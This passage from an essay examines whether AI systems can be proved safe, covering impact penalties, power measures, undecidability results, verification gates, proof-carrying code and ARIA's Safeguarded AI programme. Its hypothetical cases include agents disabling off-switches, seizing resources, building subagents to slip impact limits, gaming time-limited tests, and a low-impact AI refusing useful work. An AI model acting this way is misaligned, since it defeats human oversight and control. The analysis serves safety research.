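With λ = 1, filling the order is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and the seizure is worth 1 − 1 = 0, so the AI fills the order. With λ = 0.5, the order is worth 0.35 and the seizure 0.5, so it seizes the farm and grid. With λ = 5, both are worth less than zero, and the AI does nothing. The AI does what its owners want only if λ lies between ⅔ and 4.

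Nobody would know those limits in advance. One could start with a very high weight and lower it until the AI did something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that after a million steps with no response, the next step might skip the safe range. There may also be no safe range. If the seizure brought a task reward of 100 instead of 1, preventing it would take a λ above 100, but the AI stops filling orders once λ passes 4. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts while the system runs, and proves guarantees about the rate of violations. That helps with tuning, but the non-destruction property allows no violations.

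Counting gains as well as losses in the penalty also matters. The seizure reduces the AI's ability to grow food by 9 and increases its other two abilities. A penalty on losses alone would be 9 ÷ 30 = 0.3, so with λ = 1 the seizure would be worth 0.7, more than filling the order.

The baseline can change the result as much as the weight does. Suppose λ stays at 1 and the scale at 30, but townspeople are about to build a school on the farm, which will reduce the AI's food score to 4 unless it blocks the builders. The table compares a penalty measured from the starting state with one measured from what would happen if the AI did nothing.

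| Action | Value, compared with starting state | Value, compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −0.2 | 0 |
| Fill the order | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Fill the order and block the builders | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Seize farm and grid | 0 | 0.2 |

If impact is measured as change from the starting state, a school that other people are building counts as the AI's impact, so the AI does best by stopping the builders. It leaves them alone if impact is instead measured against what would have happened had the AI done nothing.

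Turner and colleagues saw the same pattern in five small grid worlds, each built to test for one kind of side effect. An agent that used the starting state as its baseline blocked a moving pallet that it should have left alone. Another compared the world with one in which it had never acted, and it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to be smashed. The full method compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, and it passed all five tests. It used 30 random auxiliary goals, and a simpler version needed as few as five.

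*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) emphasises that nobody had specified what counted as a side effect, which is evidence against the objection. But this evidence comes from worlds with a few objects and five possible actions. Doing nothing is also not always a safe comparison. Naiff and Goel note that a self-driving car that does nothing in a bend will crash.

The method can also miss delayed effects. In one test, an agent will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps. If an auxiliary goal earns one point for every step the agent stays on, staying on for ever is worth 250 points at the experiment's discount rate. But disabling the switch now gains only one point over doing nothing now, because the agent could still disable it at the next step. The simple penalty is therefore 1 instead of 250. The full method corrects this by looking several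 steps ahead, assuming the agent stays idle, but it can still miss effects that take longer to appear.

### Measures of power

One could also limit the agent's power directly. With a different group of co-authors, Turner defined power formally in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). The idea is to draw many goals at random and average how well an agent could do at them from its current state:

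POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

Here R is a randomly drawn reward function and V(s) is the highest total reward the agent could expect from state s onwards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next, and the fraction in front converts the total to an average per step.

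Suppose the agent can move to any one of k final states and stay there, and that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Its power is the average value of the highest of k such numbers, which is k/(k + 1). With one option it has power ½, with three ¾ and with nine 9/10. A specification could require POWER(s) to stay below some limit at all times. A low enough limit would rule out seizing the grid, because controlling the grid opens up many more outcomes.

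However, the limit applies to what an agent could do, not to what it does. An agent that already controlled a forest could turn it into paperclips without gaining any power. It would probably lose some, because a forest can be turned into many more things than a heap of paperclips can. The measure also depends on which goals are averaged. If the goals are random, being able to arrange pebbles in a particular pattern counts as much as being able to feed a city. Choosing more sensible goals again requires a judgement about what matters.

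The narrow property is also hard to define when an AI can build other agents. Naiff and Goel report Armstrong's result that an agent can get round limits on gains in its own ability by building a subagent it doesn't control, because the measure covers only the first agent's options. Limits on losses of ability don't have this loophole. Arbital describes a similar problem for impact penalties, in which an agent builds a backup that would carry out the task if the agent did nothing. Each of them can then do the whole task and count its own impact as almost zero, because the other would have done it anyway. A usable definition has to cover all of an AI's successors, as the cap on energy does, but power is harder to add up across them than energy is.

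### Absence of incentive

The remaining candidate tries to ensure that the agent has no use for more resources or abilities, rather than limiting them. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI that works in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards. The work is divided into episodes, and in each one BoMAI tries to maximise only that episode's reward. Opening the door ends the episode and sets any remaining rewards to zero. BoMAI can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, when it is too late for the effects to change any reward it is trying to get, so it would gain nothing by seizing the power grid.

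That argument works only if BoMAI believes it. BoMAI learns a model of the world from experience, and the same experience could fit either a model in which the reward is what the operator gives or one in which it is whatever number ends up in a certain memory cell. Somebody outside might later tamper with that cell, so an agent that believed the second model could have a reason to influence the outside world through the operator.

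Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused. To favour benign models, they penalise memory. A model that needs ℓ cells of memory to simulate an episode starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is ½, ten extra cells reduce the weight about a thousandfold. Keeping track of the outside world during an episode should take extra memory, so those models start at a disadvantage. The theorem is

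as β → 0, P(from some episode onwards, every model BoMAI plans with is benign) → 1.

BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes accurate, and if β is small enough, it probably also ends up using no more memory than a perfectly accurate model. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than that, so from some point on BoMAI probably uses only benign models.

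The argument depends mostly on the third fact. Cohen and colleagues support it with data showing that successful game-playing programs use more memory in larger environments. This evidence is suggestive but falls far short of the exact comparison the proof needs. The proof also assumes that the true world is among the models BoMAI considers, that no information leaves the sealed room and that nobody has tampered with the computer. Considering so many models makes the algorithm far too slow to run. BoMAI doesn't rewrite itself, so the theorem would not cover a successor that dropped the memory penalty.

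Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem does not establish the non-destruction property. It shows only that BoMAI will be unambitious from some unspecified episode onwards, and a single dangerous episode before then could violate the property. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still offers only informal arguments about that earlier period. One is that BoMAI should learn that an open door means no more reward long before it understands the outside world well enough to make elaborate plans.

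An agent with no goals for the outside world can also do damage through its answers. BoMAI tries to produce text that the operator will reward, and the operator may carry a convincing but faulty design out of the room and build it.

### Settling for an over-cautious definition

Someone who wants a proof can reply that the proof needs only a formal condition strict enough to imply the non-destruction property, not the exact boundary between hospitals and paperclip factories. That condition may also forbid many harmless things. *value laden* makes the same point with a comparison: a library of every possible book takes less information to describe than a library containing one particular book. Similarly, "avoid all large effects" could be simpler than "avoid all large effects that people would mind", even though it forbids more.

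Naiff and Goel add that people agree more about how big an effect is than about how good it is. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a high-impact act. Differing estimates of an effect's size are also easier to combine than differing views of what is good, because a cautious designer can use the largest estimate. If dₐ and d_b are the impacts that two people assign to an action, the combined measure is max(dₐ, d_b), so the AI avoids whatever either of them considers drastic.

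The objection is right about the exact property, but it doesn't rule out every useful substitute. A very low cap on energy use, counted across the AI, its successors and everything they set in motion, would prevent the AI from stripping the world of resources, and a person can see that without a theory of human values. The looser the condition, the harder it is to judge whether it still rules out everything it should, and no proof can settle that while "destructive" has no formal definition.

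However, a strict condition can also rule out actions that people want. In *Safe impact measure*, Yudkowsky (2015) requires a measure to catch every change that people might care about without raising so many false alarms that no plan counts as low-impact. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. A low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser that could deflect it, because saving the planet is an enormous change. They suggest using two AIs, one to calculate the horizontal coordinate and one the vertical. Each assumes that the other is switched off, in which case the laser will miss and its own answer will make little difference. This works for coordinates, but it fails if the AIs can see each other working. Armstrong and Levinstein also consider exempting an AI's messages from the penalty, but then the messages themselves could be dangerous.

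Competition makes over-caution a greater disadvantage. *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* lists two concerns: low-impact agents may be much harder to get useful work from, and competitive pressure leads people to cut corners on safety measures that add costs. A company whose AI turns down most profitable work has a reason to loosen the limit, and its competitors may never have adopted one.

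An AI could also do harm while staying within the limit. It could use very little energy to design a deadly virus, and this might not even violate the non-destruction property. Unrelated AIs can together exceed a safe total, as the copies of the purchasing program did. A cap of 10¹² joules a day is roughly the energy in the sunlight that falls on ten hectares of land, but a billion AIs with that cap could use as much energy as the sunlight falling on about two-thirds of the Earth's land.

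Arbital suggests a less restrictive use for a crude measure, sorting a plan's expected effects by size and showing the large ones to human operators. The operators could then approve a hospital and refuse a paperclip factory without anyone having to define the difference. The formal claim would only be that no large effect goes ahead without approval. That is easier to state than the non-destruction property, but it relies on the operators to understand what they are approving and to keep up with an AI that may be revising its plans, and itself, much faster than they can read.

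## The argument that no general proof is possible

Even if everyone agreed on a formal definition of a destructive resource maximiser, no algorithm could correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever become one. This follows from a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936, and some researchers infer from it that nobody will be able to prove an advanced AI safe. Others accept the theorem but reject the inference, because a company needs a proof only about its own AI.

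### From halting to destruction

A program halts if it eventually stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program halts. If such an algorithm existed, somebody could write a program that ran the algorithm on its own code. The program would then loop for ever if the algorithm predicted that it would halt, and halt if the algorithm predicted that it would loop, so the algorithm would be wrong either way.

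To extend this to destruction, take any program T and any input I, and let M be a paperclip maximiser. Now write a program Q with two instructions:

1. Run T on I, without affecting anything outside the computer.
2. Run M.

If T halts, Q moves on to the second instruction and becomes destructive. If T never halts, Q stays on the first instruction for ever and harms nobody. So

Q is ever destructive ⇔ T halts on I.

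If an algorithm could correctly determine whether any program is destructive, we could apply it to Q and use the answer to determine whether T halts on input I. Turing showed that no algorithm can determine this for every T and I.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues made this argument about harm to humans in general. Their version of Q runs T and then a procedure called HarmHumans. They conclude that no algorithm can perfectly contain a superintelligence, that is, block it exactly when it would do harm. They assume that the superintelligence can simulate any other program and has at least one harmful operation available. Many ordinary computers, including phones, meet the same conditions, so the theorem applies to them too. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events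 that starts a nuclear war. A mistake about a superintelligence could do far more harm than one about a phone, however.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the result to semantic properties, which depend only on the output a program gives for each input and not on how its code is written. Never outputting the word *yes* is a semantic property, but having fewer than 100 lines is not, and a computer can check it by counting. If some programs have a semantic property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The proof uses the same construction as Q, but replaces M with a program that differs in the relevant property from one that never outputs anything.

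Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes that Rice's theorem settles such questions for machines in general. Some caution is justified because a program's outputs don't determine what it does to the world. A program that is harmless when connected to nothing might be destructive when connected to a factory. The argument from Q avoids this problem as long as the machine and its surroundings are fixed and M would be destructive in those surroundings.

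Non-destruction is a safety property, so a long enough exact simulation of an agent and its surroundings would reveal any agent that becomes destructive. But the company wants to confirm that its AI is safe. Simulation could never confirm that a safe agent is safe, and no algorithm can do so for every program.

### Judging one program instead of all

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research group, replied to Alfonseca and colleagues in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. The reply points out that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Likewise, the purchasing program's limit has a proof even though its planner could be any program.

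One of Alfonseca and colleagues' illustrations now supports this reply. A busy beaver is a simple machine that starts with a blank tape, writes as many symbols as possible for a machine of its size, and then halts. In 2021 nobody had proved which machine with five internal states was the busy beaver. The record-holder ran for 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 other machines seemed to run for ever and nobody had proved that they did. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size, but in 2024 an online collaboration called bbchallenge produced a computer-checked proof that the record-holder is the five-state busy beaver.

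Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think it useless for a superintelligence, because a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any program and would take the state of the world as input. The language is not a serious obstacle. Sawada verified the FM9801 processor, which was designed to run other people's programs, without verifying each of those programs. The state of the world is a bigger problem, because the proof would need a model of the AI's surroundings, as a proof about the autopilot would.

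*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, published in 2026, argues from Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem that powerful enough AI will behave unpredictably. (Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.) But unpredictable behaviour can still have limits, as the purchasing program's behaviour does.

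A better reason to doubt the reply is that a powerful AI may be too complicated for anyone to prove much about it. Legg (2006), in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied programs that predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. For every such predictor p, there is a sequence that p gets wrong at every step. A program only slightly longer than p can generate this sequence by running p and outputting whichever digit p doesn't predict.

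Now suppose that p can eventually learn any sequence that a program of at most n bits can generate. The sequence that defeats p can't be one of these, so generating it takes more than n bits. But p plus a few fixed instructions does generate it. If K(p) is the length of the shortest program that does what p does, then

K(p) > n − c

for some constant c, which covers the extra instructions. A predictor that can learn all sequences up to a high level of complexity must therefore be very complex itself. Legg adds that beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's theorem limits what mathematics can establish about prediction algorithms.

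This result is about proving that a program predicts well, which a safety proof doesn't need to show. It is a bigger obstacle to a safety proof if an AI's safety depends on how all its parts work together.

Around the same time, on a blog, Legg sketched a separate proof that nobody could prove an AI Friendly. According to Nintil's *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, the sketch "wasn't solid". A commenter there who had read the outline took its main argument to be that proving an AI powerful and safe would include proving it powerful, and that Gödel's theorem prevents this. The commenter replied that researchers could instead try to prove "if this AI is powerful, then it is safe". That seems a good answer, since the proof would not have to establish that the AI is powerful. The post argued that provably Friendly AI was impossible, but its author later added a note expressing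 more optimism.

### Systems that keep changing

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no restriction makes a system's alignment verifiable while the system remains general and free to rewrite itself. The argument begins with a system that doesn't change. An ideal method of verifying such a system would be sound, complete and tractable, where tractable means that the time needed doesn't grow unmanageably with the size of the problem.

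Rice's theorem rules out a method that is both sound and complete for all programs with unlimited inputs. Restricting the question to finite computers only partly avoids this limit. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure, so no algorithm can correctly certify every property that holds across all possible finite hardware. For a single finite system, a verifier could in principle check every case, but this may take far too long. A perfect way to play chess exists, for example, but no computer could find it by working through all of the game's roughly 10⁴⁴ positions. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no method can be sound, complete and tractable at once.

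A method can still be sound and tractable if it sometimes fails to certify a safe system. The limits also concern the worst case. The proof about the purchasing program holds on a computer of any size, and it didn't require examining each possible computer.

For self-modification, let Φ be an update rule that turns each program x into its successor Φ(x). Gumbau Mezquita asks whether an algorithm could determine, for every x, whether the next update will preserve x's status as safe or unsafe. No algorithm can, under three assumptions. Programs that behave alike must have successors that behave alike. A program that never outputs anything must count as unsafe and have an unsafe successor. At least one safe program must have an unsafe successor. Preservation of status is then a semantic property that holds for some programs but not others, so Rice's theorem applies.

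Gumbau Mezquita infers that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general. A small example shows that this does not follow. Suppose every successor runs its predecessor, adds two if the answer is even and non-negative, and replaces any other answer with −1. A program counts as safe here if it always gives an answer and the answer is never negative.

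All three assumptions hold here. Each successor's behaviour depends only on its predecessor's behaviour. A program that never produces an output is unsafe, and so is its successor, which waits forever. The program that always outputs 1 is safe, but its successor outputs −1. So no algorithm can determine for every program whether its status as safe or unsafe will stay the same. However, if the first program always outputs 0, its successors output 2, 4, 6 and so on. Their behaviour keeps changing, but a one-line induction proves that they are all safe. The theorem rules out an algorithm that works for every starting program, but not a proof that all the successors of a particular program are safe.

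An AI's designers may also be able to choose the update rule. If a sound gate controls every update, no safe program has an unsafe successor, and the third assumption is false. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting an AI to a fixed set of permitted changes can avoid the theorem, but with some loss of its ability to improve. The assumption about programs that output nothing is also a poor fit for the non-destruction property, because an AI that does nothing is not destructive. This is easy to fix, because Rice's theorem requires only that some programs keep the status and others do not.

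Gumbau Mezquita objects to having one AI supervise another, because a supervisor able to understand a general AI would have to be a general AI too, and would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. The objection is fair if the supervisor has to work out for itself what the AI will do. A proof checker avoids the regress because it doesn't have to be intelligent or to change.

Gumbau Mezquita also shows that a verifier that only observes a program's behaviour on finitely many inputs can wrongly approve one that behaves well only on those inputs. This seriously limits testing, but a verifier that examines the code can do better, as the proof about Liu's addition program showed.

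### A candidate that does the opposite

A company with a self-modifying AI could use a gate that judges only the changes the AI proposes, not every possible program. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gate still cannot be perfect if the proposals can depend on it.

Their gate has to decide whether a candidate q is better than the current agent p. To keep the proof simple, they give a program a score of 1 if it outputs 1 when its input is 0. It scores 0 if it outputs anything else or never halts. Suppose that p scores 0 and that somebody has built a gate V that always reaches a decision, accepts only improvements and accepts every improvement. The candidate q then works as follows:

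- Run V on p and q.
- If V accepts q, output 0.
- If V rejects q, output 1.

To do this, q needs access to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. If V accepts q, q scores 0 and is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, q scores 1 and is a real improvement, so V is not complete. Therefore, no gate can have all the properties V was supposed to have. Moser and colleagues also provide a computer-checked version of the proof.

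Rice's theorem already implies that V cannot exist. The new proof adds a method for building a candidate that defeats any given gate. According to Gumbau Mezquita, Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2023) noted that impossibility results of this kind share the same underlying technique. Turing's program did the opposite of what the halting algorithm predicted, as Legg's sequence did with its predictor.

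Moser and colleagues also show that no search program can always meet a weaker requirement than a perfect gate. The program receives a list of candidates and has to return one improvement if the list contains any. It doesn't have to judge the rest, and it may read the code that generated the list. In their counterexample, the first entry on the list outputs 0 if the search program picks it and 1 otherwise, and every other entry is a copy of p. If the search program picks the first entry, that entry is not an improvement. If it doesn't, the first entry is the only improvement on the list, and the search program has returned either nothing or a copy of p.

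Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time. If it always finishes, it has finitely many possible runs for each candidate, so an ordinary program could check them all and calculate the exact probability of acceptance. If that program accepted whenever the probability was at least one half, it would be a perfect gate without coins, which is impossible.

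Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists, and an AI might learn to predict the gate's decisions from earlier ones. The theorems cover only fully automated procedures, so they don't apply to a gate that consults a human, though the human might still misjudge such candidates.

For the non-destruction property, the gate only has to decide whether a candidate is acceptable, without comparing it with p. Let D be a candidate that runs the gate on its own code, then becomes a paperclip maximiser if the gate accepts it and does nothing for ever if the gate rejects it. The gate is unsound if it accepts D, and incomplete if it rejects D, because D is then harmless.

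But accepting D is a far worse mistake than rejecting it, because accepting it could lead to everyone's death, while rejecting it only deprives the company of a program that would have done nothing. Once the gate has rejected D, anyone can prove from a record of the gate's run that D is harmless. The gate itself can't use that proof to accept D, because D would behave differently if accepted.

### What a time limit restores

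Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by limiting how long programs may run. A program now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the search program considers a fixed number of candidates, each generated within a time limit. The search program can therefore run every candidate for T steps and return one that scores higher than p. A candidate designed to do the opposite of the search program's decision would have to run the search program first, which takes more than T steps, so the candidate scores 0.

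This works because running out of time counts as failure. For a "never" property it would count as success, since a program that has done nothing for T steps has broken no rule. Suppose a gate runs each candidate for T steps and accepts it if nothing destructive has happened. D is still running its copy of the gate after T steps, so the gate accepts it. D's copy then finishes and returns "accept", and D becomes a paperclip maximiser. The test correctly shows that D is not destructive within T steps, but the company wanted to know whether it ever would be.

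A time limit can mislead even when no program is trying to outwit the gate. Moser and colleagues construct a series of agents that each attempt a fixed set of tasks. The measured score counts only tasks solved within the time limit, while the true score counts every task the agent eventually solves. With six tasks, the series looks like this:

| Version | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved late | Failed | True score |
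|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one task and drops another. The gate accepts every update because the measured score rises, but the true score falls from 6 to 3. With 2k tasks, the measured score rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k.

A similar series could hide the seizure of resources. Suppose version 0 of an AI would seize three farms during the test period and none afterwards, and each update removes one seizure from the test period and adds two after it. After three updates, the AI would seize no farms during the test and six afterwards. Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation from time to time with a longer limit. That would reveal the loss in their example, but an AI that seizes farms may already be in operation by then.

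### Building only machines that halt

A time limit gives more protection if it applies to the AI in operation as well as to the test. D could then not act after the T steps the gate examined. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building only AI systems guaranteed to halt. Melo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can judge an arbitrary AI, but see this as a reason to design safety into the system from the start. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists other properties that nobody can determine for an arbitrary AI, and the same reply applies to those.

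Many neural networks already halt on every input, because each answer takes a fixed number of additions and multiplications. If the input is L bits long, a verifier could try all 2ᴸ possible inputs and check every output. The problem is therefore decidable, but this method is rarely practical. With 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, a computer that checked a billion inputs a second would need around 40 trillion years. Melo and colleagues also describe a faster method, which divides the inputs into regions where the network behaves simply and examines the regions.

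The guarantee can disappear when a developer puts the network in a loop, as in an AI agent that keeps working until it decides that it has finished. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. Another suggestion is a utility function that includes the cost of time,

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) rises with time until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter forces the agent to stop, whereas the utility function only gives it a reason to, and only if the agent really does maximise U.

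In one sense every real computer is a machine of this kind. A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ possible states, so a program running on it without outside input must eventually halt or repeat itself. But Melo and colleagues point out that even a million bits allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, far too many to examine. They want designers to impose limits small enough for people to check.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite machine provides no assurance about the next one that self-modification might produce. This is a good objection to checking every input of each new version. It is weaker against another proposal by Melo and colleagues, which is to start with components proved to have the desired property and combine them only in ways proved to preserve it. The same inductive method works for the purchasing program.

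Guaranteeing that a machine will halt also doesn't make it safe. As Melo and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantee only makes the machine's safety decidable. An AI that is certain to halt could still start a paperclip factory a minute before its deadline and leave it running. It could also build a successor with a fresh counter, as the purchasing program could.

### What a cautious gate gives up

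The theorems allow a gate that accepts a change only when it comes with a proof that a checker confirms. If the proof system is sound, so is the gate, and it always reaches a decision because every proof is finite. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must reject infinitely many real improvements.

Likewise, the gate must fail to accept infinitely many programs that never become destructive. A computer can list every program the gate would accept by working through all possible proofs. If the list left out only finitely many safe programs, somebody could add those by hand to complete it. One could then judge any program by searching the completed list while simulating the program to see whether it became destructive. Either the search or the simulation would eventually give an answer, so this would be the algorithm that Turing's theorem rules out.

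A gate could fail to accept infinitely many safe programs and still accept some version of every useful one, because every behaviour can be written as a program in infinitely many ways.

When the gate tests for a safety property, developers can systematically produce a version of a program that it can accept. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that checks each output before release and replaces any that breaks the rules with a harmless one. Suppose an AI is safe but nobody can prove it. If developers add the filter, they only have to prove that the filter works. Because the AI was already safe, the filter never changes its outputs, so the AI behaves as before, though more slowly. A gate that accepted only filtered programs would therefore exclude no safe behaviour. No filter can do the same for improvement, because replacing bad outputs with harmless ones doesn't make a program useful.

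Like a gate, the filter must also cover successors, and Löb's theorem is a separate obstacle for an agent that tries to prove its successor's reasoning sound. The filter must also recognise a destructive action before it happens. This means checking that r + a ≤ 100 for the purchasing program, but for an AI that can send emails, hire people and design machines, the filter would have to predict what each message might lead to.

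## The proposal to verify each change or action instead of the mind

A company may not need to understand its whole AI if it can check each thing the AI is about to do. However large and obscure the AI is, it must find a proof for every self-modification, or every dangerous action, and a small trusted program must check that proof before the AI can proceed. Without a proof, the AI can't proceed, even if the change or action is harmless.

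### Proof-carrying code

The method comes from operating systems. A kernel, the core of an operating system, can read and write all of a computer's memory, so running a stranger's code inside it is fast but risky. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, designed a kernel that accepts such code if the code brings a proof that it is harmless. They called this proof-carrying code, and it works as follows:

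1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy, which sets out what the code may assume when it starts, what it must never do, and which rules of proof they accept.
2. The programmer runs a fixed procedure over the finished code. The procedure works backwards from the last instruction to the first and produces a logical formula. If the formula is true, the code can't break the policy.
3. The programmer finds a proof of the formula, usually with an automated theorem prover, and attaches it to the code.
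4. The kernel runs the same procedure over the code it has received, which gives it its own copy of the formula, and checks that the attached proof really proves that formula.
5. If the proof passes, the kernel runs the code without any further checks.

One of Necula and Lee's examples involves a table in which each entry has a tag and, eight bytes further on, a number. A user's code may read both, but it may change the number only if the tag is not zero. Suppose the code adds one to the number whenever the tag allows it. If the tag is at address *a*, the formula is roughly

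in every permitted starting state, a and a + 8 are readable, and if the tag is not 0, a + 8 is writable.

The policy guarantees exactly this, so the proof is short. If somebody deletes the instruction that tests the tag, the kernel computes a new formula, which requires a + 8 to be writable whatever the tag is. The new formula doesn't follow from the policy, and the old proof doesn't match it, so the kernel rejects the code. The kernel needs no information about who wrote the code or whether anyone has tampered with it.

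The checker was about five pages of C code and took 1.4 milliseconds for this example. Necula and Lee also tested four packet filters, small programs that determine which network messages an application receives. The kernel had to check each filter only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran about ten times faster than standard ones, which the kernel interpreted and checked as they ran. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, and sometimes a person had to supply a fact about arithmetic. None of the filters contained a loop, which would have required an invariant.

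When an AI modifies itself, it takes the programmer's place and the gate takes the kernel's. But a proof shows only that the code satisfies the policy. Necula and Lee's policy restricts memory access, so a program could satisfy it and still email an order for a thousand paperclip machines. They note that a policy could also control the use of resources. The purchasing program's limit would be such a policy, though it would cover only the purchases that the program counts.

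### Extending the method beyond the computer

In *Provably safe systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed extending proof-carrying code to everything a dangerous AI might use. Computer chips would not run powerful software without a proof that it met agreed standards. Drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories would have secure hardware that made similar checks before the machines operated. If a terrorist group used an AI to design and spread a virus, the design program, the laboratory machine and the drones would each require a proof that the group couldn't supply. A paperclip maximiser would presumably be blocked in the same way when it tried to take over a steelworks. Further rules would govern changes to the rules.

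People would keep control of the specifications, with AI helping to write them. The AI could write the code and the proof, but never the checker. A checker can be very small. One for general mathematics takes only 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that most of the verified systems would not be neural networks, because their inner workings look too messy to verify. An AI would first learn a skill, and then a person or another AI would convert what it had learned into ordinary code, as with the network that learned to add.

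Tegmark and Omohundro called this the only path to AI that people can be sure of controlling. Their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful malicious AI may find it. That inference is sound for a complete description of a finite machine. But the shortest proof could be too long for anyone to write down, so failing to find one doesn't mean the system has a flaw. Tegmark and Omohundro grant that a system could be safe without anyone having proved it, but argue that people would then have to trust evidence that a clever adversary could manipulate.

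A DNA synthesiser can't check a proof that a molecule is harmless unless somebody has described what molecules do to people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, makes this description a separate part of the system, called a world model. The world model predicts what the AI's outputs would do, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the model.

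Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The lowest level has no model. Higher levels use black-box simulators, then models that human experts have audited, then models proved to follow from the laws of physics. The highest level consists of specifications that hold in every possible world and so don't need a model. The limit on the purchasing program's counter is a specification of this kind, which helps to explain why its proof was so short. A limit on what is actually in the warehouse would need a model of the warehouse.

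They rank specifications in a similar way. The highest level covers everything people might want in every context, which is close to what friendliness requires. A cap on energy use would rank much lower, among hand-written rules for limited properties.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could list a range of things each person might do, so nobody would have to predict human behaviour exactly. The verifier would then have to show that the specification holds for everything in that range. But if the range includes following any bad suggestion the AI makes, few useful messages may pass verification.

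The "guarantee" can also be weaker than a proof. The verifier may instead provide an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing. Errors in the world model add to the risk. If the model has a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe in the model is safe for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The assurance therefore weakens with each step, as it does when people test modifications separately.

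### What happened to the programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded an attempt to put these ideas into practice. In the founding document of a research area called Mathematics for Safe AI, Dalrymple (2023) argued for combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. Within that area, ARIA set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA described the programme's original aim as building a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

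The programme's aim has since changed. In a revised plan from May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wrote that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and models. It also cancelled a planned call for projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. According to ARIA's programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is funding eight cybersecurity projects, and Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

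In August 2026 ARIA moved Mathematics for Safe AI into a broader research area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. According to a notice now attached to Dalrymple's document, the remit continues in full and the move affected no active funding.

ARIA's reasons for changing focus concern the speed of AI progress and whether people would adopt gatekeepers, and they don't show that the proofs are impossible. A gatekeeper offers little protection against an AI whose owner doesn't use one. The new focus is still useful for the non-destruction property because an AI that can break into the gate's computer can ignore the gate. There is some evidence that verified software can resist such attacks. Ammann cites a US defence programme in which verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.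 But a protected gate would still need a specification of what counts as destruction.

### How much a gate can accept without proofs

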